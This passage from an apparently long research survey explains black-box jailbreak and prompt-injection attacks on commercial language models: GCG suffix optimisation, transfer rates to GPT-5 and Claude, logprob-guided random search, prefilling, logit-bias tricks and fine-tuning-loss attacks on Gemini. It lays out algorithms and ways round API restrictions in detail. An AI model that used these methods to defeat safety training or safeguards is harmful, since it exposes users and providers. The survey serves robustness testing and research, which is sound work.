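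These results make the companies' services look more vulnerable than they were. In the MetaMind test, the researchers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 that later became customary for small photographs. They had also created the target models themselves, on their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that customers were meant to train the Google service in that experiment on their own data, whereas Google had already trained its Cloud Vision service on a large dataset that outsiders could not see.

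In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) came closer to the conditions of attacking a finished commercial product. They used five public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They tested attacks meant to produce any wrong label and attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

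When Liu and colleagues altered photographs to make one network mislabel them, the other four networks labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly. But when they aimed for a particular wrong label, the other networks gave that label in at most 4% of cases. They then optimised each image against four networks at once and tried it on the fifth, which gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network they had held out. The reasoning is that an image that fools several models probably exploits something they have in common.

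Liu et al. (2016) sent adversarial images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service they had not queried to build the attack. Of the images meant to produce a chosen label, 57% of those built on a single network and 76% of those built on four received labels unrelated to the photograph. Only 2% of those built on one network received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 18% of those built on four. Clarifai used different categories from ImageNet, so the researchers had to judge by eye what counted as close.

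The difference between the two goals matters for language models. A prompt injection has to make a model do one particular thing, such as send an email to a given address, so it is closer to the harder goal. A jailbreak falls between the two, because many different answers would satisfy the attacker but a garbled one would not.

### Why attacks carry over

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave an early explanation of transfer, which was that a harmful change to an image lines up with the model's weights, so models that learn similar weights have similar weaknesses. Liu and colleagues checked this on their five ImageNet networks and found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, so the direction that raised the error fastest in one network was nearly irrelevant to another.

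Liu and colleagues also mapped the region around an example photograph in which each network still gave the right label, and the outlines of these regions nearly coincided. An image that crosses one network's boundary will therefore often cross the others', even though the shortest path across the boundary is different for each. Liu and colleagues call this a partial explanation of why attacks transfer. Unlike them, Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's, perhaps because the substitutes had learned from the target's own labels.

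*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises later theories, which look at what the models learn. According to one, different networks learn the same "non-robust" features, patterns that help to predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. Networks that learn from similar data tend to learn similar patterns, so an attack on such a pattern will work on all of them. Another theory gives more weight to how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are.

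Language models also learn from much the same internet text. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) interpret successful transfer between models as a sign that they share weaknesses in how they represent text. However, a jailbreak has to defeat a model's safety training, which differs between companies, so shared training data may help attackers less than it did with images.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

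*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds a short run of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

An attacker on a classifier can simply raise the error on the correct label, but a chatbot has no correct label. GCG therefore uses a target string, usually the opening words of an answer that agrees to help. The hope is that a model that has started to comply will carry on. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds this opening:

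$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log P_\theta\big(y^{*}\mid p\,\Vert\,s\big)$$

Here *p* is the request, *s* the suffix, *y\** the target string, *θ* the model's weights, and the double bar joins two pieces of text. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with the target string, and grows as that becomes less likely. The search for a better suffix runs as follows:

1. Fill the suffix with placeholder tokens, typically 20.
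2. Write each token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries. For each position in the suffix, this gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss.
4. Draw a few hundred candidate suffixes, each of which swaps one token for another that the gradient favours.
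5. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. This is the "greedy" step.
6. Return to step 2 until the model produces the target string or the attacker runs out of steps.

The attacker has to check the candidates because the gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. Only the gradient in step 3 needs the weights, while step 5 needs the probability the model gives to the target string.

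To get a suffix that works more widely, the attacker minimises the total loss over several requests *i* and several open models *m*:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{m}\sum_{i}-\log P_{\theta_m}\big(y_i^{*}\mid p_i\,\Vert\,s\big)$$

The search normally adds the requests one at a time, starting each round from the suffix it found for the earlier ones. Using several models follows the same reasoning as Liu and colleagues' attack on four image networks.

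In 2023, attack suffixes found on open models also worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although later researchers could not always repeat those results. The method for counting successes was also crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method and prints its list of about thirty phrases typical of refusals. Any reply without one of these phrases counted as a success, so a model that rambled or changed the subject would raise the attack success rate (ASR). The list also includes "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word would count as a failure.

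### Injections from a small open model

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GCG on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo in four settings: office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as deleting a file. After each run, a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, so they didn't have to judge success from the agent's text.

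The researchers placed 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. Their target string was a sentence in which the agent confirms that it will obey, which worked better than the exact command the agent would have to issue. They discarded any candidate that would split into different tokens when the agent read it, the problem that had nearly ruined Chen and colleagues' attack. Some injections were tailored to a single case whose details the attacker knew. Others, which the researchers call universal, had to work on tasks the attacker could not foresee, so they optimised these over 18 training cases.

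Their alternative to GCG was a tree-of-attacks search, in which a language model writes and revises the injections, much as in the search by Nasr and colleagues. The tree-of-attacks search beat GCG by a wide margin on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters.

| Attack on Qwen3-4B | One known case | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, with the weights | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Search, with text only | 44.6% | 45.2% |

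The search was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours to produce a universal injection, compared with 21.9 hours of computing for GCG. GCG matched or beat the search only with universal injections in the office tasks.

The gradients added little. In two of the four settings, Hofer and colleagues had GCG choose replacement tokens at random, and it succeeded in about 33% of attempts, compared with about 25% when it followed the gradients. Chen and colleagues had seen something similar on Llama-3-8B. If gradients barely help on the open model, a GCG-based transfer attack is weak to begin with, and any failure on a closed model may be partly due to the method.

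One transfer experiment took 20 cases for which GCG had found a working injection on Qwen3-4B and tested those injections, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Model | Injection for one case | Universal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
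| GPT-5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The injections stayed fairly effective on models almost sixty times as large in the same family, but mostly failed on models outside it. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in design and training are a bigger obstacle to transfer than size. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. They suggest that it may have more in common with Qwen than the other closed models do, but they have no direct evidence for this.

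Every case in the experiment had already worked on the surrogate, which gave transfer a fair chance in that respect. But all the injections came from a single small model, and Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that optimising against several at once might have raised the rates on other families. For images, optimising against several models had raised the success rate for a chosen label from almost nothing to as much as 46%.

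### GPT-5 under transfer and under direct attack

The same study shows what the transfer test missed on GPT-5. Besides sending it ready-made injections, the researchers ran the text-only search directly against it, with GPT-5 replying to each attempt. This direct attack used the same 80 cases and automatic check as the transfer test.

The study reports two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over all attempts. Success@N is the share of cases in which at least one of *N* separate attempts at building and testing an injection succeeds. The study set *N* to four and ran each injection six times because the agent did not always react the same way, so a case apparently counts as broken if any of 24 trials succeeds.

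GCG injections from the open models succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts on GPT-5. The direct search reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.5% with injections for a single case and 4.7% with universal ones. Success@N differed much more, at about 14% for the single-case injections and 30.0% for the universal ones. If Success@N is the share of cases broken in at least one of N trials, the universal injections broke roughly twice as many cases but worked in only about one in six trials on those cases, compared with about one in three for the single-case injections. For a user with a mailbox full of untrusted messages, a 30% chance that a persistent attacker finds a way in matters more than the 4.7% average.

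These figures depended on which model wrote the injections. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in that role, the universal ASR fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. A test using only the weaker attacker would have made GPT-5 look almost immune. On GPT-5, universal injections also failed in every travel-booking case, a setting the researchers had left out of the training cases.

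The successful injections suggest that attacks from Qwen did not carry over because the two models were vulnerable to different kinds of text. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that posed as an urgent order from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. The injections that worked on it looked like a normal part of the task, such as payment details in a bill the user had asked the agent to process. GPT-5 also tended to ask for more information before acting, which can stop an attack even if the model has not recognised it as one.

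Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on small open models in general don't transfer to GPT-5, but they measured this only for GCG's injections, not for the readable ones. They do cite a large public competition in which 95 attacks succeeded on Qwen but not on any closed model.

### Close relatives

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, show how much transfer can improve when the surrogate is a close relative and the attack on it is strong. They studied defences that train a model further to ignore instructions in outside text. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during such training. Their attack, Checkpoint-GCG, finds a suffix for the earliest checkpoint, uses it as the starting point for the next, and so on up to the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that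 a suffix that works on one is usually close to a suffix that works on the other.

Against SecAlign, one of these defences, ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in up to 96% of cases across the three models defended with SecAlign. It also found a single suffix for the Llama model that worked on 75.3% of 198 new prompts, while ordinary GCG's best suffix worked on none.

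They then tested both suffixes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta had built from the slightly newer Llama-3.1 and an updated version of the defence. The suffix from Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 63.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.2% to 70.2%), and the ordinary suffix never succeeded. An attacker who also had the target's weights needed only five more optimisation steps to reach 78.3%. But suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models with the same kind of defence had no effect on the Llama target.

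The test was easy because the attacker only wanted the model to begin its reply with a particular word, and every model tested was open. A normal attacker also lacks the developer's checkpoints. Yang and colleagues got around this for open models by mixing the weights of the undefended and defended versions in gradually changing proportions, which gave them 51 artificial checkpoints. The attack then succeeded on 90% of 20 samples.

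OpenAI trains some of its closed models, including the GPT-5 series, to rank instructions by their source, which is the same general idea. Outsiders don't have the weights or the exact training recipe, so they cannot build a model that similar. The nearest substitute may be an open model from the same company. Hofer and colleagues attacked one of Google's open Gemma models, but the injections they sent to Gemini were built on Qwen, so they did not test whether attacks transfer from Gemma to Gemini.

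Ordinary GCG had a transfer success rate of zero in Yang and colleagues' tests because its suffix had already failed on the surrogate model. Researchers who report a failed transfer should first show that the attack worked on the surrogate.

### Which suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues studied what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. On each of four open models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B), they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. They also tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the other questions. They used a larger language model to judge the answers, and its judgments matched those of human judges 98.65% of the time.

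Their explanation relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found inside language models. To compute it, they take the model's activations at the end of many harmful prompts, average them, and subtract the same average for harmless prompts:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a^{\text{harmful}}_{i}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a^{\text{harmless}}_{j}$$

Adding *v* to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. The "push" of a suffix *s* on a request *p* is the amount by which it moves the activations away from refusal:

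$$\text{push}=\langle a_{p},v\rangle-\langle a_{p\Vert s},v\rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how far the activations point in the refusal direction, first without the suffix and then with it. Suffixes with a stronger push transferred to new questions more often on all four models. In a joint analysis of several factors, push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the strength of the refusal triggered by the question itself mattered more. Similarity in topic between questions explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the question they were built for but worked on others.

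The comparison between models is smaller and covers only Qwen and Llama 3.2. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to jailbreak, worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the researchers could not find any factor that predicted success. If this holds for other pairs, suffixes built on a weakly protected open model should transfer poorly to a well-protected closed one.

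The analysis mostly shows correlation, so Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward a stronger push. In tests on Llama 3.2, the best setting raised a suffix's average success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%. This is a large relative gain, but most suffixes still failed on most questions. A customer also can't use the push to predict whether a suffix will work on a closed model, because computing it requires the model's activations.

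### What a success proves and a failure leaves open

A successful transfer attack proves that the closed model has a weakness, because the model did something it should have refused to do. Confirming this does not require the model's weights.

A failed transfer proves much less than a successful one. The attack may have been weak even on the surrogate (the open model it was built on), the surrogate may have come from the wrong family or had too little safety training, or a filter may have blocked the text. Testers can rule out some of these explanations by using several surrogates and many suffixes and by reporting success rates on the surrogates too, but they still won't know how the target would respond to an attack designed for it.

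The clearest case is GPT-5-mini, on which the injections built on Qwen succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts. The search by Nasr and colleagues had broken the same model in 75% of cases on the same benchmark. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different selections of tasks and the search had hundreds of tries at each case. Even so, a company that cited the 2% as evidence of security would badly mislead its customers.

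High transfer rates can also mislead when the targets are old. Rajput and Subramanyam trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes that other researchers optimised against open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It produces new suffixes in a fraction of a second, without further search. They report an ASR of 99% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate is more than double that of the best competing method with the same number of samples. A request counts as broken if any sampled suffix succeeds, so these rates also depend on how many suffixes the attacker tries.

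Those two targets date from 2022 and 2024. They are useful for comparing attacks, but a rate of 99% on GPT-3.5-Turbo is weak evidence about the closed models that companies were selling in 2026. Hofer and colleagues' low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more relevant to those newer models, though they are for injections, not jailbreaks.

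## Query experiments that use token probabilities

Unlike in a transfer attack, the attacker in a query attack sends requests to the target model and uses each reply to improve the next request. A refusal gives the attacker little information, but logprobs can show progress even while the model refuses. The strength of a query attack therefore depends on which numbers the provider's API returns, and providers have changed this several times.

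### Scores in place of gradients

Researchers first developed query attacks on image classifiers that return a score for each label. An attacker who can see the scores can estimate the gradient that PGD needs without having the weights. ZOO ("zeroth-order optimisation"), an attack from 2017, raises one pixel value a little, lowers it a little, and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

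Here *x_i* is the pixel value, *e_i* is a change to that value alone, and *h* is the size of the step. Each value takes two queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient would take more than half a million queries. ZOO instead updates only a few values at a time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* saves queries by shifting the whole image in random directions and averaging those directions, weighted by how much each one changed the score. It also covers services that show scores for only a few top labels. In that case, the attacker starts from a picture of the wanted label, so that label's score is visible from the start, and then moves the picture step by step towards the original photograph.

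Square Attack changes a randomly chosen square patch of the image, keeps the change if the loss improves, and otherwise undoes it. It doesn't estimate a gradient, yet it beat the white-box methods on k-Winners-Take-All.

Transfer attacks mostly could not make a classifier give a particular wrong label. Query attacks can do this to an ImageNet classifier nearly 100% of the time with a few thousand queries, as Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) note in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. Estimating a gradient from queries requires tiny changes to the input, which text does not allow. Square Attack uses random search, which does not need tiny changes, so its approach was easier to carry over to text.

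### Random search on language models

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, applied random search to chatbots. The three had also helped to invent Square Attack. Their method has two parts. One is a template, a fixed text that surrounds any harmful request and pushes the model to open its answer by agreeing. The other is a suffix that the attacker improves by trial and error:

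1. Change a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Send the prompt to the model and read the logprob of the agreeing first word.
3. Keep the change if the logprob went up, and undo it if not.
4. Repeat until the model gives the harmful answer or the budget runs out.

In symbols, with request and template *p*, suffix *s* and agreeing first word *y*₁, the attacker accepts a new suffix *s′* if

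$$\log P(y_1\mid p\,\Vert\,s')>\log P(y_1\mid p\,\Vert\,s)$$

This search uses the probability of only one agreeing word, whereas GCG's loss covers a whole target sentence, so each attempt takes a single query. The researchers also used logprobs to write the template, checking on GPT-3.5 Turbo which instructions made that word more likely. For difficult requests, they started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

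The method was tested on 50 harmful requests, and an attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10. The search results in the table generally include the head start from easier requests.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, general template | 0% | Not much higher |
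| GPT-4o, template written for it | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2, general template | 8% | 12% |
| R2D2, template written for it | 90% | 100% |

R2D2 is an open model trained to resist GCG. It seems to have learned to refuse prompts with a certain structure, and a template with a different structure got past it almost without any search. A tester who used only the general template would have measured an attack success rate of 12% on R2D2 and near zero on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude, as the image researchers did, that testing with ready-made attacks can greatly overstate robustness.

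The search succeeded on 100% of requests on Llama-2-7B without using the weights, while GCG, which needs them, had succeeded on 54% in earlier work. Part of that difference comes from the template, which plain GCG lacks. Still, the result fits with the experiments on open models in which gradients added little once the attacker could read the probability of the wanted reply.

An ASR is only a lower bound, but Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that no attack can improve on a rate of 100%, provided the judge is right. They concede that an answer with a perfect score may still be of no use to a criminal, although success rates were also near 100% in almost all cases under three other judges. They optimised each suffix for one request on one model, so the results show that a patient attacker could get an answer to each of the 50 requests, not that one prompt worked for all of them.

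The logprobs from the closed models were noisy. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, the logprobs still varied. This noise can make a useless change look like an improvement, and the search may keep it. The attack still succeeded, but they say the randomness made it less effective.

### Claude, which returned no logprobs

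Anthropic did not return logprobs for its Claude models, so the researchers could not use random search on them. They tried transfer instead, optimising a suffix on GPT-4 and sending it to Claude several times. They also tried prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's API that let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply. With prefilling, an attacker could write the agreeing words directly instead of searching for a prompt that produced them.

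| Model | Transfer from GPT-4 | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

The 100% figure for Claude 2.1 is too high. Reaching it took up to 100 attempts per request, and the researchers read the answers and found that GPT-4 had wrongly counted around 20% of them as harmful. Such errors stayed below 5% on the other models.

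Claude 3 Opus looked completely robust in the transfer test but showed no robustness in the prefilling test. The model was the same in both tests, but the attacker used a different part of the API. Anthropic could also withdraw prefilling without changing the model. The 100% attack success rate would then no longer describe what customers can do, but the weakness behind it could remain.

### Searching with help from an open model

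Random search has no guidance about which changes to try. GCG gets that guidance from the target's gradients, but it needs the weights only to shortlist promising changes. Hayase and colleagues, and Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues in *PAL* (2024), therefore made the shortlist with an open model, called a proxy, and queried the closed target to choose from it. The proxy doesn't have to share the target's weaknesses as closely as the surrogate in a transfer attack does, because it only has to suggest good candidates.

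Hayase and colleagues tried to make the model output an exact harmful sentence, which is harder than a normal jailbreak. On open models, suffixes optimised with GCG on one model and sent unchanged to another never achieved this. When the researchers attacked Vicuna-7B using the larger Vicuna-13B as a proxy and could also query the target, they succeeded 38.8% of the time.

The attack's closed target was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues text instead of chatting. The goal was to make it output each of 574 sentences exactly, with at most $1 of API use per sentence. The attack succeeded for 79.6% of the sentences at 10 cents or less each, and for 86.0% at 20 cents or less. The whole experiment cost $80. The proxy was Mistral 7B, a model without safety training. It would have been useless as a surrogate in a transfer attack because it had no refusals to overcome.

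The reported success rates partly reflect the tendency of text-completion models to continue repeated text, which a chat model with safety training might not share. For 28% of the sentences, no search was needed because the starting prompt repeated the sentence and the model continued the repetition. Success reached 97.9% for sentences of up to 20 tokens but dropped sharply for longer ones.

Hayase and colleagues also built a version with no proxy, which tries one replacement at each position and then concentrates on the position where the replacement helped most. Their methods got text past OpenAI's moderation service, a separate classifier that flags harmful content, nearly 100% of the time.

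### What PAL cost

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose API returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. When the model is about to refuse, a word of agreement is rarely among those five, so the attacker usually could not see its logprob. The API also had a feature called logit bias, which lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to block unwanted words.

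A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. Two tokens in the same reply go through the same conversion, so the difference between their logprobs equals the difference between their logits. An attacker can therefore query once normally and once with a large bias *b* on the wanted token *y*, which forces it into the top five, and then subtract the bias again:

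$$\log p_y=\log p'_y-\log p'_1+\log p_1-b$$

The subscript 1 marks the token that was most likely without the bias, and the dashes mark values from the biased query. Suppose the normal query gives the top token a logprob of −0.1. With a bias of 30, the wanted token gets a logprob of about 0 and the former top token gets −18. The wanted token's true logprob is 0 + 18 − 0.1 − 30 = −12.1, a probability of about 1 in 180,000, which is too low for the API to have listed the token without the bias.

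This trick is exact but expensive. The target sentences were about 18 tokens long, each token took two queries, and each step of the attack compared 32 candidates:

$$18\times 2\times 32=1{,}152\ \text{queries per step}$$

The researchers allowed 25,000 queries per request, which would be enough for only 21 steps of GCG, which normally runs for 500. To stay within that limit, they dropped weak candidates early. If a candidate prompt does not make the model produce the first word of the target sentence, the attacker skips the other 17 words. This can in theory discard the candidate with the best overall score, but the queries saved far outweighed the occasional mistake.

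The table compares PAL with a tree-of-attacks search, which uses only the model's text. It gives the share of 50 requests that produced answers people judged clearly harmful, and the average cost of the first success. In one version of PAL, the attacker also trained the proxy on the target's replies during the attack.

| Target | Text-only search | PAL | PAL with trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
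| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 80%, $1.34 | 78%, $0.24 | 84%, $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 58%, $1.68 | 70%, $0.53 | 74%, $0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4%, $3.85 | 48%, $1.54 | 42%, $1.93 |

Two of the success rates for the text-only search (80% and 4%) come from earlier work that counted slightly differently. The researchers treated Llama-2-7B as though they could reach it only through OpenAI's API. Logprobs made a very large difference on that model, and a tester with only text would have thought it almost immune.

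PAL was cheaper than the text-only search but needed far more queries. On the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a success took an average of 3,700 queries with PAL and 29 with the text-only search. PAL was cheaper because its queries are short, while the text-only search uses paid GPT-4 calls to judge every reply. A provider is more likely to notice thousands of nearly identical requests than a few dozen different ones. Sitawarin and colleagues mention detecting such requests as a possible defence, but say it is unclear whether this would work for language models.

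The logprob of a target sentence is also an imperfect guide to whether a jailbreak will succeed. Only 6 of the 37 successful jailbreaks on the November version repeated the target sentence. In the others, the model agreed in different words or went straight to the harmful content. Raising the probability of one sentence seems to make the model more likely to comply in general, but it is hard to predict by how much.

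### What logprobs reveal about the model

Logprobs also give away information about the model itself, and this is probably what led OpenAI to restrict them. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *d* numbers, written *g*, into one logit for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z=W g,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{v\times d}$$

*W* is a table of weights with *v* rows and *d* columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but *d* is usually only a few thousand. Every list of logits is computed from *d* numbers, so at most *d* lists can be linearly independent, and any further list is a linear combination of those. Someone who collects full lists for many different prompts can count how many are independent to find *d*, the width of the model, which indicates roughly how large the model is.

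In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the full lists from the top five logprobs and the logit bias, using much the same subtraction as PAL. OpenAI gave them permission to attack five of its models. For two older models, ada and babbage, they found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and recovered the whole last layer for $4 and $12, apart from a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only the width, at a cost of $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

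Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently developed the same idea and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding size. Nearly 6,000 lists of the model's token probabilities gave them a value between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought this was too high, because corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate, and guessed that the true size was 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two.

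Stealing the last layer does not give an attacker gradients. The layer is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer, though no one had taken exact weights from a commercial language model before.

Finlayson and colleagues think the leak has benefits for customers. Each model's outputs stay within a limited space of its own, which works as a signature. In a test on the open Pythia models, an output from one training checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it. An outsider could use this to detect changes that a provider has not announced. If the outputs change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained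 the whole model.

### How the API changed

OpenAI once let customers send a text and get back the logprob of every token in it, so an attacker or tester could score a whole target sentence with one query. OpenAI removed this option around September 2023. The attacks by Hayase and colleagues and by Sitawarin and colleagues worked around the restriction but needed many more queries.

OpenAI began to return logprobs for its newer chat models in December 2023. Sitawarin and colleagues compared what the main providers offered in early 2024.

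| API | Logprobs | Logit bias | Logprobs for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | None | No | No |
| Google (Gemini) | None | No | No |
| Google (PaLM 2, text) | Top 5 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Top 5 | Yes | No |
| Cohere (text generation) | All | Yes | No |

In March 2024, after Carlini and colleagues had reported their attack, OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias no longer affected the reported logprobs. This broke the subtraction trick, and with it the original versions of PAL and the attack by Hayase and colleagues. Google also changed its API in response to Carlini and colleagues' attack. According to Hayase and colleagues, an attacker could still work out hidden logprobs in May 2024 by gradually changing a token's bias until that token ranked first. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that getting a full list of probabilities this way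 takes about 800,000 requests, compared with 25,000 when the API returns logprobs.

OpenAI increased the number of logprobs it returned during this period from the top five to the top 20, so random search still worked. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, two months after the restriction, with 100% success. They needed no logit bias because their template usually brought the agreeing word into the top 20. The image attacks that started from a picture of the wanted label also relied on making the right score visible.

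In 2025, some smaller providers such as Cohere still returned every logprob, OpenAI returned 20, and others returned none. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the top logprobs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so OpenAI apparently still offered them for that model. But a provider may return logprobs for an older model and not for its newest one. An attack that used logprobs can therefore be impossible to repeat on a later model, even if that model is no more robust.

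### Protecting the model and testing it

The case for restricting an API feature is strongest when the feature leaks weights and few customers need it. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost about ten times as much when they could not use logit bias and logprobs together, so they suggest that providers allow either one but not both in the same request. They also consider removing logit bias, adding noise to the outputs and limiting the number of biased queries per prompt, but note that each has drawbacks for honest customers. Finlayson and colleagues say that the leak is too small to help a competitor much and that being able to check on a provider matters more.

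The March 2024 change seems to have had little effect on robustness tests, because random search worked without logit bias. Removing logprobs entirely hinders them much more. On Llama-2-7B, PAL succeeded about ten times as often as the text-only search. On Claude 3 Opus, the researchers could not run a search and found nothing by transfer. They learned how weak the model was only because another API feature happened to make an attack possible.

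Hiding logprobs provides some protection because real attackers lose the same signal as testers. However, Sitawarin and colleagues note that attacks would still work when people rewrite their prompts by hand or with another language model. A tester also cannot tell from outside how much of a low ASR comes from the model's safety training and how much from the missing logprobs. This resembles gradient masking, except that the API hides the signal and the model may be no harder to break than before. A provider could avoid much of this problem by giving logprobs to selected testers and withholding them from the public.

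### The same signal from a fine-tuning service

Hiding logprobs in the normal API may not prevent attacks if another product returns a similar number. Google, OpenAI and Amazon let customers fine-tune their models, and these services report the loss during training so that customers can see whether it is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the reported loss to attack Google's Gemini models.

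The training loss is the same kind of number that GCG tries to minimise, but normally it describes a model that is changing. If the customer makes the training steps extremely small, the model stays practically the same, and the reported loss describes the original model:

$$\text{reported loss}\approx-\log P_\theta\big(y\mid p\,\Vert\,s\big)$$

The attacker submits candidate prompts as training examples, with the forbidden reply as the target output. The aim is to learn which candidate makes that reply most likely, not to train the model.

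Google had not documented exactly how it calculated the loss, so the researchers ran experiments to partly work it out, and found the loss noisy but usable. The service also shuffled the examples before training and reported the losses in the shuffled order, so the researchers constructed a set of examples from which they could roughly infer that order.

The researchers attempted prompt injection under stricter rules than usual. The injected text had to be short, and the model had to give the attacker's answer and nothing else. In one example, a program calculates the area of a circle, and a comment in the code tells the model to report the result as 10. Gemini sometimes gave the wrong answer but also told the user that a comment had overridden the calculation, a warning the researchers set out to avoid.

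On a standard set of injection tests, the attack succeeded in 65% to 82% of cases, depending on the Gemini model. Injections built for one Gemini model also worked fairly often on others. As a rough comparison, *Hacking Gemini*, a popular account of the work from United Nations University, says that ordinary injections usually succeed less than half the time on Gemini.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted the service in early April 2025. Customers could no longer make the training steps small enough to leave the model unchanged, and they had to train on at least four examples at a time, which prevented them from matching a reported loss to a single input. Labunets and colleagues warn that such limits can also hinder honest customers, who need fine control over training and accurate reports of its progress. Google cannot simply screen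 for the attack, because the training jobs it uses look the same to the company as any others.

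## Query experiments that use only the model's text

An attacker who gets no logprobs from a closed model can still send it text and read the reply. Any customer can do this, and the provider cannot remove this access without withdrawing the product.

### Image attacks that need only the label

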